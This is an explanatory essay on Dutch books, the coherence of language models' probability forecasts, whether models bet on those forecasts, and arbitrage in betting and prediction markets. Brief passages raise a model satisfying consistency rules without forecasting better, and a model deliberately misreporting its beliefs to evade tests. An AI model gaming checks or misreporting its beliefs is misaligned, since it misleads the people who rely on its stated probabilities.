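The guaranteed profit per dollar staked is also the margin the agent would need to avoid a sure loss. Suppose the agent pays slightly less than its stated price for every ticket it buys and charges slightly more for every ticket it sells. Each cent of this margin on a $1 ticket reduces the exploiter's profit by one cent per dollar staked. A margin of 1.11 cents would therefore protect the model in the example, even though its probabilities would still be incoherent.

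Arbitrage profits are comparable only if the agents faced the same events. Adding an event can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, because the exploiter can always ignore the new bet. Large sets of events are also hard to check, since 20 unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it is fast in every case. Checking only a few related statements at a time is much easier, but an exploiter who does this will miss some Dutch books.

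### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date. They showed language models each stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The models answered each question in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and gave probabilities to four decimal places. Andrews and Sarkar made 365,100 queries, 345,500 of them to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

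The average arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021, about the same as against an agent that gives rain and no rain a 50.2% chance each. This was the lowest average of the 15 models, which included newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of it. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, similar to an agent that gives rain and no rain a 70% chance each. Answering 50% to all 14 questions would be slightly worse, at 0.25, because four non-overlapping ranges can't each have a 50% chance.

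The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. This is probably partly because nobody can predict daily returns well, which leaves little room for one model to be more accurate than another.

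The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain of one wrong outcome has an arbitrage profit of zero. A model that had memorised the returns would also have an arbitrage profit of zero, and memorisation is a possible concern for models whose training data extended past the sample dates.

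Andrews and Sarkar did not offer the models any bets, so their experiment doesn't show whether models bet as they forecast. If the models did trade at these prices, a margin of about 0.2 cents on each $1 ticket would protect GPT-OSS-120B from a guaranteed loss on an average stock-day. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents.

### Why the answers don't fit together

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Unlike a random-utility chooser, the model gives stable answers that contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times and found that 95% of the answers were identical every time. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book therefore lowered the profit only modestly.

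The model can avoid the contradictions when it gets the questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one query, the arbitrage profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar contrast with 30 sets of questions about politics, markets and other news. When each question had its own chat, nearly every model broke each rule of probability in more than half of the sets that tested it. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. An exploiter would therefore do best to collect prices from separate chats, where the model can't compare a new answer with its earlier ones.

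Incoherence also grew when the events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and asked about 14 events for each. Adding 16 questions about both stocks, such as whether both returns would fall below −1, raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average in the basic test. Having more events would probably raise the profit anyway, so they also compared sets of eight events with different connections. In the linked sets, some of the joint events (four in the two-stock sets, two in the two-day sets) together made up another event in the set, so to be coherent, their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the dispersed sets, the joint events never completely made up another event. Arbitrage profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for the same stock on two days.

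The model's forecasts became more coherent when it was given a count of how many past returns fell in each range, but much less coherent when it was told to count the returns itself, start from those frequencies and then apply judgment. Naming the company raised the guaranteed profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

Irrelevant remarks from the person asking could raise the profit up to tenfold. Remarks that had a clear effect included mentions that the person had drunk coffee that morning, had a phone battery at 70%, or felt scared about the stock. The two largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and one that said "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

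That last note is a special case because it accompanied questions about both an event and its opposite. A model that gave some weight to the person's hunch would raise both probabilities. Each answer might be reasonable given what the model had read in that session, but together they would allow a Dutch book. The remark about coffee would not make such answers reasonable, because it contains the same irrelevant information whichever event the question is about.

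A model may also give inconsistent probabilities because it was trained on text by people who disagree. Dragonevskiy imagines two equally prolific authors who tend to write in different styles, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. A model that has learned to predict their text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 60% in one style and 40% in the other, because the style is evidence of who is writing. An exploiter could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for $0.40 in one style, sell it for $0.60 in the other and keep $0.20 either way. More data would not remove the difference, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

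Small models show gaps of this kind. Dragonevskiy gave them the same statements as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Betting on the difference would earn an average of 0.15 per unit staked from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 from one with 7 billion. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but not about mountain heights or river lengths.

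### Other ways to score incoherence

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts against ten rules instead of searching for every possible Dutch book. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. They generated sets of related questions from forecasting websites and news articles and put them to eight models from 2024.

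Their exploiter trades with a logarithmic market maker, which moves its price as she trades. If she moves the price of an event from p to q and the event happens, she earns log q − log p. If it doesn't, she earns log(1 − q) − log(1 − p). She therefore profits more from an error of a given size when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose one agent gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by 10 points, and the linear program gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05 for each. The logarithmic measure gives 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The larger penalty makes sense if small probabilities matter, because 89% for the event implies 11% for its opposite, eleven times the 1% the agent stated.

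Paleka and colleagues ignored small fluctuations by counting a violation only if it was at least as bad as the 50% and 60% pair. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini still failed more than half of the tests with an event and its opposite. The results also predicted accuracy to some extent. Across models, the total violation had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news. Errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations only slightly weaker, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the relationship may reflect better models doing better at everything. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities had much stronger correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. Violations of the rule about opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, so they aren't a reliable guide to accuracy.

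Checking only selected rules can also miss a Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives three events a probability of 50% each but says that no two of them can happen together. Any pair passes because its probabilities add up to 100%, but all three add up to 150%, which is impossible for events that exclude each other. The linear program uses all the answers at once and finds an arbitrage profit of about 0.083.

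*From Prompts to Posteriors* records only whether a Dutch book exists, on the grounds that an exploiter can make the profit as large as desired by raising the stakes. But measuring profit per unit staked solves that problem, and a count of violations hides large differences. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. Each pair counts as one violation, but the arbitrage profit is 0.025 for the first and 0.115 for the second.

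A yes-or-no result also depends heavily on the experimenter correctly judging how the questions are logically related. One pair of questions in *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and whether they would "strike down" the same restrictions. The paper treats these as the same event and counts Qwen 2.5's answers of 70% and 60% as a violation. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a lower probability for the second question is coherent. The numerical ranges in the stock study avoid this kind of ambiguity.

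These measures all concern bets that the exploiter could place at the same time, so they would miss a diachronic Dutch book. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* describes a test of how statistical and machine-learning models update their forecasts. The test draws possible new data from the model's own forecast, updates the model on each draw, and compares the average updated forecast with the present one. The two are equal if the model is coherent. In experiments on choosing what data to collect next, incoherence often led selection rules that should have been equivalent to different choices. The harm from those disagreements depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

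### Training models to be coherent

The simplest remedy is to replace the incoherent probabilities afterwards with the nearest coherent ones, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared changes. This always improves the total Brier score. If an agent gives rain and no rain 60% each, its squared errors add up to 0.52 whatever the weather. Changing both to 50% reduces the total to 0.50. Individual forecasts can still get worse. If it rains, the change makes the forecast for rain worse but improves the forecast for no rain by more. The guaranteed improvement equals the sum of the squared changes, so it would be tiny for a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B.

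Paleka and colleagues tried a similar correction with GPT-4o mini. Their program generated questions related to the original one, asked the model for all the probabilities, found the consistent prices that an arbitrageur would trade towards, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy such rules could learn to do so without forecasting any better. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and paraphrases.

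Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. Computing it doesn't require knowing what actually happened, and by de Finetti's theorem, a penalty of zero means that the answers are fully coherent. Because the penalty doesn't favour one coherent set of beliefs over another, Andrews recommends combining it with other training signals. Those signals may improve coherence by themselves. He cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for correct forecasts and found that it also broke fewer consistency rules, although they hadn't trained it on them.

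Rewarding a model for well-calibrated confidence may not stop it from violating the laws of probability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that common ways of improving calibration left these violations unchanged. In 31% of cases, models were less confident about the logically easier of two questions. In a companion paper, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, they trained a model by penalising it for being open to four types of Dutch book. It became more coherent than a model trained to improve its Brier score, including on questions unlike those used in training.

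In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, a simulated trader bet against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using pairs of statements that were either opposites or the same statement in two formats. The model's training penalty rose with the trader's guaranteed profit. For statements and their opposites, the typical profit fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only to answer factual questions. But in two of the four runs, the model could no longer answer questions that required a chain of reasoning better than chance. The training failed either by making the model give 50% to every statement or by making it give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

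Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements with known answers mostly solved the problem. Over ten runs, the profit from opposites averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without either penalty, and the profit from differences between formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. The model answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, versus 83% for the comparison group. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

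The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit from opposites to 0.118, but only the trader's penalty reduced the profit from differences between formats. The trader doesn't need a list of valid bets. When Dragonevskiy mixed genuine Dutch books with decoys and let a small neural network choose between them, the network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the genuine ones.

The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter model, which lost the ability to tell true statements from false ones in one of four runs. This did not happen in four further runs with different settings. A low arbitrage profit can also be misleading. Before any of this training, the larger model's typical profit on questions in a single format was already close to zero, but the model was almost completely certain of nearly every answer, including those about fictional people and objects. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter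 model from a different family, had a higher typical profit of 0.019 but was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones.

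## Checking whether agents bet on the probabilities they state

A linear program can find a Dutch book in an agent's stated probabilities, but the agent loses money only if it takes the bets. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that a language model can give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to less than 1, and assumes that the model will therefore accept a bet the bookmaker can't lose.

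Suppose an agent says that each of two horses has a 60% chance of winning the same race. As with the rain tickets, an exploiter could make a Dutch book by selling the agent a ticket on each horse for $0.60 that pays $1 if the horse wins. But suppose the agent buys a ticket only when the price is below $0.45.

| Winner | Agent's total at $0.60 a ticket | Agent's total at $0.44 a ticket |
|---|---|---|
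| First horse | −$0.20 | +$0.12 |
| Second horse | −$0.20 | +$0.12 |
| Any other horse | −$1.20 | −$0.88 |

If the agent pays $0.44 a ticket, it is gambling but doesn't face a sure loss. The exploiter also can't profit by buying the tickets from the agent if the agent won't sell them for less than the $0.60 it thinks each is worth. So although the agent's stated probabilities are incoherent, nobody can make a Dutch book against it with these two tickets.

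The same limit may not protect the agent from a larger set of bets. If the race has only three horses and the agent would pay $0.44 for a ticket on any of them, the exploiter can sell it all three for $1.32 and pay out only $1. An agent can also be exploitable when its stated probabilities are coherent. If it gives rain and no rain a 50% chance each but pays $0.55 for a ticket on either, the extraction computed from its stated probabilities is zero, yet the exploiter makes $0.10 by selling it both tickets.

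### Asking in one session and betting in another

To find out whether a model bets on its stated probabilities, an experimenter can ask for a probability in one session and offer bets at nearby odds in others. If the model says 0.60, the experimenter offers to sell it a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, at prices such as $0.50, $0.55, $0.65 and $0.70, several times each. In further sessions, the experimenter offers to buy the same ticket at those prices. A model that bets on its stated probability will buy at the two lower prices and sell at the two higher ones. If the model behaves differently, the exploiter should look for a Dutch book in the prices at which the model trades.

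Asking for the probability and the bet in separate sessions stops the model from matching its bet to a number it has just written. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that asking people about their beliefs can influence what they do next, whereas a language model can state its belief and choose its action in separate contexts.

However, a model may give different probabilities in different sessions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So a bet in a new session may disagree with an earlier probability even if the model always bets on what it believes at the time. Asking for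 the probability in two separate sessions shows how much disagreement to expect from this variation alone.

### Betting against the stated probability

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared language models' probabilities with their bets on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models. They measured each model's belief both by asking for a probability and by reading the probability it gave to answering "true" rather than "false". In a separate prompt, they told the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and required it to bet.

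The prompt also told the model what to maximise. With linear utility, it should stake everything on the side it considers underpriced. With logarithmic utility, it should stake a share of its capital equal to (p − m)/(1 − m), where p is its own probability for that side and m is the market's. For example, if the model's probability is 55.4% and the market's is 45.4%, it should bet $18.30 of a $100 capital.

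Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than if they had bet nothing.

The models seem to have based their bets on something other than their stated probabilities. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the mismatch, because when Pal and colleagues offered mispriced bets on a fair coin, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models always staked the right amount. Random error doesn't explain it either, because a model choosing sides at random would agree with its stated probability about half the time. The bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 85–90% between the sides each model chose under the two kinds of utility.

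The models may have revised their probabilities after seeing the market's, which they were shown only when they had to bet. Moving part of the way towards the market's probability would not change which side was the better bet. A model that adopted it entirely would have no reason to prefer either side, but still had to choose one. The wording may also have mattered, because the sample prompt for the Metaculus questions illustrates a bet on "yes" but not one on "no", while the prompt for the coin toss illustrates both.

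The experiment shows that a Dutch book computed from the models' stated probabilities might include bets they would refuse. An exploiter would first have to learn the models' betting prices, which could be incoherent in a different way. Because the models couldn't decline to bet, the experiment doesn't show how much an exploiter could take from them.

Pal and colleagues also tested how models change their beliefs. They gave each model part of a patient's medical data, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. The second answer typically differed from the one implied by the model's earlier probabilities, by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A diachronic Dutch book can exploit such differences only if the model accepts bets both before and after it gets the new information.

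### Beliefs and decisions without a known utility function

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models what to value in order to identify the best bet. Yamin and colleagues avoided this by testing for patterns that should appear whatever the model values. They asked GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate context, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each.

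The main test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to decide. If, among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses have the disease more often than those it clears, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. The other test checks whether the model's choices shift consistently towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises.

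All 16 combinations of model and task failed the main test, most by a small margin. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5–6% for the other three models. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly failed.

These tests allow for any attitude to risk, so a model could pass both and still refuse every bet in a Dutch book. The agent that states 60% and won't pay more than $0.45 would pass if it followed that rule consistently. Passing shows that the stated probability could be guiding the model's choices, but it doesn't show the prices at which the model will trade. Yamin and colleagues add that the tests couldn't detect a sufficiently sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

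They also checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning one more detail. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore state incoherent probabilities and still act on them, which is what someone would need to exploit it.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra, on kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They described the same decision in three ways. In one version, the model should act if the probability was above one-third. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. This bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 −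 p, so the threshold is again one-third.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the decision was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and their answer to a single question about probability predicted their other choices more than 90% as well as all their other answers combined. Recent models' stated probabilities are therefore probably a better guide to their bets than Pal and colleagues' results suggest. But the bets were all equivalent to buying a ticket that pays $1 if it wins for between 5 and 33 cents, so they provide little evidence about how models trade near even odds.

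### People betting on Linda

Psychologists have used bets to test the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of respondents chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

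Someone who would bet on these judgments is easy to exploit. Suppose she would sell a $1 ticket on "bank teller" for $0.20 and pay $0.30 for one on "feminist bank teller". An exploiter who makes both trades gains $0.10 at once, and his ticket pays out whenever hers does.

Some critics think people commit the conjunction fallacy only because they read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", or understand "probable" more loosely than mathematicians do. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) used clearer statements and asked people about bets, so that the meaning of "probability" no longer mattered. The fallacy was as common as under standard instructions. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) also discouraged the "but not a feminist" reading and still found that people often valued a bet on two things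 both being true more than a bet on one of them.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*. They gave the Linda question to 361 students, some of whom could discuss it in pairs or groups of three before answering individually. Some students received $2 whatever they answered. Others learned that there was a correct answer and that they would get $4 for choosing it.

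| How students answered | Wrong, with $2 for any answer | Wrong, with $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| After discussion in pairs | 48% | 13% |
| After discussion in threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics. But their students were answering a quiz rather than betting on Linda. The researchers told only the group that could earn $4 that there was a correct answer, which may have alerted those students to a logical trap. The wording of the problem also mattered about as much as the payment. When the researchers removed the word "single" from Linda's description, 36% of students answering alone made the error without the reward, and 28% made it with the reward.

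The two betting studies are a better guide to whether people would be exploited, because an exploiter offering a bet wouldn't mention that one choice is a mistake. The quiz is more useful for showing what might protect them, such as a warning or a conversation with a friend.

### Caution, suspicion and play money

Risk aversion can hide exploitability if an experimenter offers only large bets. For example, an agent with $100 and logarithmic utility might give each of two mutually exclusive events a 60% chance. It would pay at most about $47 for a ticket that pays $100 if one of the events happens. If it judges the two tickets separately, an exploiter who sells it both collects at most about $94 and may have to pay out $100. But the same agent would pay almost $0.60 for each $1 ticket, so the exploiter can guarantee a profit with small bets.

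If an agent's stated probabilities are only slightly incoherent, even a small reluctance to bet can prevent a guaranteed loss. A margin of half a cent on every $1 ticket would have protected GPT-OSS-120B from such a loss on 85 of the 100 stock-days that Andrews and Sarkar studied.

Risk aversion can also make a coherent agent look exploitable if the experimenter assumes it would sell at its buying prices. Suppose an agent gives rain a 50% chance but is too cautious to pay more than $0.45 for a ticket on either rain or no rain. Those prices add to $0.90, but an exploiter couldn't buy both tickets from the agent for that, because it would want more than $0.50 for each.

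Agents may also refuse a bet because they suspect that the person offering it knows more than they do. Suppose an agent gives a horse a 60% chance and thinks the seller is equally likely to know nothing about the race or to know the result already. A seller who knows the result will offer the ticket only if the horse has lost. In 100 such races, the agent would expect to get the offer 70 times, and the horse would have won 30 of those 70 races. After getting the offer, the agent should therefore value the ticket at about $0.43, even though it honestly stated a probability of 60%.

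This suspicion protects the agent against strangers, but it can hide how much the agent would lose to a seller it trusts. To separate suspicion from disbelief in the stated probability, an experimenter can let a random device set the price and choose who buys and who sells, and explain this to the agent in advance. The offer then contains no information about the event. If the agent accepts these offers but refuses the same ones from a seller who chose to make them, it is refusing out of suspicion.

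Play money can make a model look more or less exploitable than it is. Pal and colleagues told the models that no real money was involved, and Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, used a fictional currency to test whether betting would reveal how confident models were. A model that loses nothing by accepting a bad bet may accept one it would refuse when spending a user's money, which makes it look more exploitable. A compulsory bet or a habit of accepting any offer can have the same effect. But a model may also treat an imaginary bet as an arithmetic exercise and check the odds more carefully than it would during a real purchase, which would hide its exploitability. An experimenter could give the model a budget that it needs to complete a task, so that any money it loses on bets reduces what it can achieve.

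## Sure bets in betting exchanges and prediction markets

In betting markets, people make Dutch books with real money. The exploiter doesn't have to persuade anyone to trade, because bookmakers and other bettors have already posted the prices at which they will bet. But those prices come from many people who may disagree, so a guaranteed profit against the market doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent.

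### The arithmetic of a sure bet

Many bookmakers quote decimal odds, which give the total that a winning $1 bet returns, including the stake. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on Ana to win a tennis match, and another offers 2.05 on her opponent, Bea. A bet that returns $1 if Ana wins costs 1/2.10, or $0.476, and a bet that returns $1 if Bea wins costs 1/2.05, or $0.488. Together the two bets cost $0.964 and return $1 whoever wins, a guaranteed profit of 3.7%. Gamblers call this combination a sure bet. Someone with $100 would stake $49.40 on Ana and $50.60 on Bea and collect about $103.74 whoever won.

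On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other and the exchange takes a commission from the winners. With a 5% commission on winnings, odds of 2.10 are worth only 1 + 0.95 × 1.10 = 2.045, and odds of 2.05 are worth 1.9975. The two tickets now cost almost $0.99, so the profit falls to about 1.0%, and a 7% commission would eliminate it. The commission reduces the profit this much because it applies to the winning bet's full gain of about $54, while the bettor's overall profit before commission is only $3.74.

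Neither bookmaker needs to have made a mistake. The table adds the odds that each might offer on the other player.

| | Odds on Ana | Odds on Bea | Cost of a $1 ticket on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bookmaker | 2.10 | 1.80 | $1.032 |
| Second bookmaker | 1.85 | 2.05 | $1.028 |
| Best odds from either | 2.10 | 2.05 | $0.964 |

Nobody can make a Dutch book against either bookmaker alone, because each bookmaker's two tickets together cost more than $1. But the bookmakers disagree about the odds. The first may think Ana has a 46% chance and be glad to sell a ticket on her for 47.6 cents, while the second may think Bea has a 47% chance and be glad to sell a ticket on her for 48.8 cents. If someone buys both of these tickets, the two bookmakers are sure to lose money between them, as with Christensen's married couple.

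Bookmakers can also create sure bets by managing their risk. *Optimal Mark-up and Arbitrages in the Betting Market* (2012) argues that a risk-averse bookmaker should keep adjusting its odds to make its profits less volatile, even though this opens gaps between its odds and other bookmakers'. In the online betting market, such gaps appeared daily and offered an average return of 1.14% before costs, though bettors as a whole could still expect to lose 5.67%.

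### Odds that bookmakers won't honour

A sure bet requires at least two separate bets, and the bettor may be unable to place the second at the odds needed. Suppose the bettor has staked $49.40 on Ana when the odds on Bea drop to 1.80. Covering Bea now costs $57.63, so the bettor must either pay $107.03 in total to collect $103.74 or leave the first bet uncovered and gamble on Ana. Some traders try to cause this problem. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes someone who used ten accounts to post fake sure bets on a speed-skating event, apparently to lure automated traders into buying one side.

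In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues recorded odds for 2,132 matches in six European football leagues during the 2012–13 season. They collected each set of odds within 30 seconds so that a bettor could have used them together. Using a linear program to search 13 types of bet for the combination with the highest guaranteed return, they found sure bets in 545 matches (25.6%), though a bookmaker can refuse such a bet. Franck and colleagues had earlier found sure bets in only 0.8% of matches when they compared traditional bookmakers, but in 19.2% when they added a betting exchange.

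Grant and colleagues attribute the high figure to the presence of two kinds of bookmaker. Position-takers, such as Ladbrokes and William Hill, seldom change their odds and accept that some results will cost them money. Book-balancers, such as Pinnacle and SBOBet, keep changing their odds to attract bets on all sides. In the day before a match, SBOBet's odds changed between consecutive checks 77% of the time, compared with 12% for Ladbrokes.

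Position-takers can leave their odds unchanged because they choose their customers. They may even offer generous odds to attract the public, since they can turn away anyone who bets only at those odds. The *Guardian* reported that Bet365 cut one customer's maximum stake on racing to £1 after she turned £7,000 into about £54,000 in a day. A 2016 survey suggested that British bookmakers had closed around 20,000 accounts in six months. About half of the 545 sure bets required a bet on the favourite with a position-taker. Grant and colleagues conclude that account restrictions generally stop people from exploiting sure bets.

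Bookmakers restrict some risky bets as well as sure bets. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) reports an experiment that placed 265 real bets over five months, all ordinary, risky bets at unusually generous odds. The bets earned 8.5%, a profit of $957.50, but bookmakers limited some of the stakes. The odds in a database are therefore an unreliable guide to how much money bettors can actually make, since the people most likely to exploit those odds may not be allowed to bet.

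### The same event at two prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens (Yes) or if it doesn't (No). The largest platforms include Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. When two platforms price the same event differently, a trader can try to make a sure bet by buying Yes on one and No on the other.

Fees remove some of these opportunities. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), Kalshi's usual fee on a contract with price p is 0.07 × p × (1 − p), rounded up. That is about 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and a third of a cent at 5 cents. A one-cent gap between platforms is therefore unprofitable near even odds but may be profitable on a long shot.

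The trader also has to wait for the money until the event is settled, because the two platforms won't cancel a Yes contract on one against a No contract on the other. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the example of a nearly certain No contract that would earn about 4.2% but tie up the buyer's money for most of a year. Part of the discount pays the buyer for waiting, so the price of roughly 96 cents doesn't mean that traders see a 4% chance of losing. Similarly, a full set of Yes contracts that costs 97 cents with a year left until settlement looks like a Dutch book but may pay less than a savings account.

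Sometimes the two contracts cover different events. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that Kalshi used readings from Central Park to settle its contracts on New York's highest temperature, while Polymarket used readings from LaGuardia Airport. A trader who bought "above 80°F" on one platform and "not above 80°F" on the other for the same day could lose both bets.

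Gebele and Matthes used language models to look for matches among more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6% were related to an event on another platform. Even for the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from consistency after trading costs.

Gebele and Matthes's main case is the 2024 US presidential election, in which traders bet $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Before the result, the gap between the platforms' prices for Donald Trump averaged about 3 cents and at times stayed as high as 7 cents. Kalshi charged no fee on this market, but it would pay only after the inauguration, while Polymarket would pay once the major news networks had called the race. Buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi would normally have been safe, since anyone inaugurated would already have been declared the winner. But both contracts would have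 paid nothing if the networks had declared Trump the loser and he had taken office anyway, a conceivable outcome that Gebele and Matthes acknowledge in a footnote.

These costs may not explain every gap. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always put all available money into the highest-yielding match and held it until settlement. The trader made 15 trades in 800 days and gained 1,219%, or about 19% a trade. However, this simulated gain is based largely on the midpoint between buying and selling prices, with an allowance for typical costs. The largest apparent gaps are also the most likely to come from prices at which nobody could trade much.

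### Contracts that are logically linked

Contracts on different events can also constrain each other's prices. If J.D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, a Republican has won it, so a contract on Vance should never cost more than one on the Republicans. If Yes on Vance costs 30 cents and Yes on the Republicans costs 27, a trader can buy Yes on the Republicans for 27 cents and No on Vance for 70. At least one of the two contracts will pay $1, and both will if another Republican wins.

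Inconsistencies among several contracts are harder to see. Suppose an election depends on three undecided states, and a candidate needs two of them to become president. For each state, a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins there costs 70 cents. A ticket that pays $1 if the candidate becomes president costs 50 cents. Any three of these four prices could be right together, but all four can't be. An exploiter sells one ticket on each state for $2.10 in total and buys two on the presidency for $1, which leaves $1.10 before any payouts.

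| States won | Received on presidency tickets | Paid on state tickets | Exploiter's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | +$1.10 |
| 1 | $0 | $1 | +$0.10 |
| 2 | $2 | $2 | +$1.10 |
| 3 | $2 | $3 | +$0.10 |

A real presidential election has about 51 such contests, counting Washington, D.C. With two possible winners in each, there would be more than two quadrillion combinations of results. The linear program that finds the best Dutch book would need to check the profit in every combination, so researchers have looked for ways to set prices that prevent Dutch books.

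Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule does this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. If the program has sold q tickets that each pay $1 on one complete outcome, such as a particular winner in every state, the price of that outcome is exp(q/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes. A larger b makes prices move less with each purchase. The prices of all outcomes add up to $1, and the price of any other contract is the sum of the prices of the outcomes in which it pays. All the prices therefore come from one probability distribution, which by de Finetti's theorem rules out a Dutch book. When someone buys a ticket on a state, the prices of contracts on the presidency adjust automatically.

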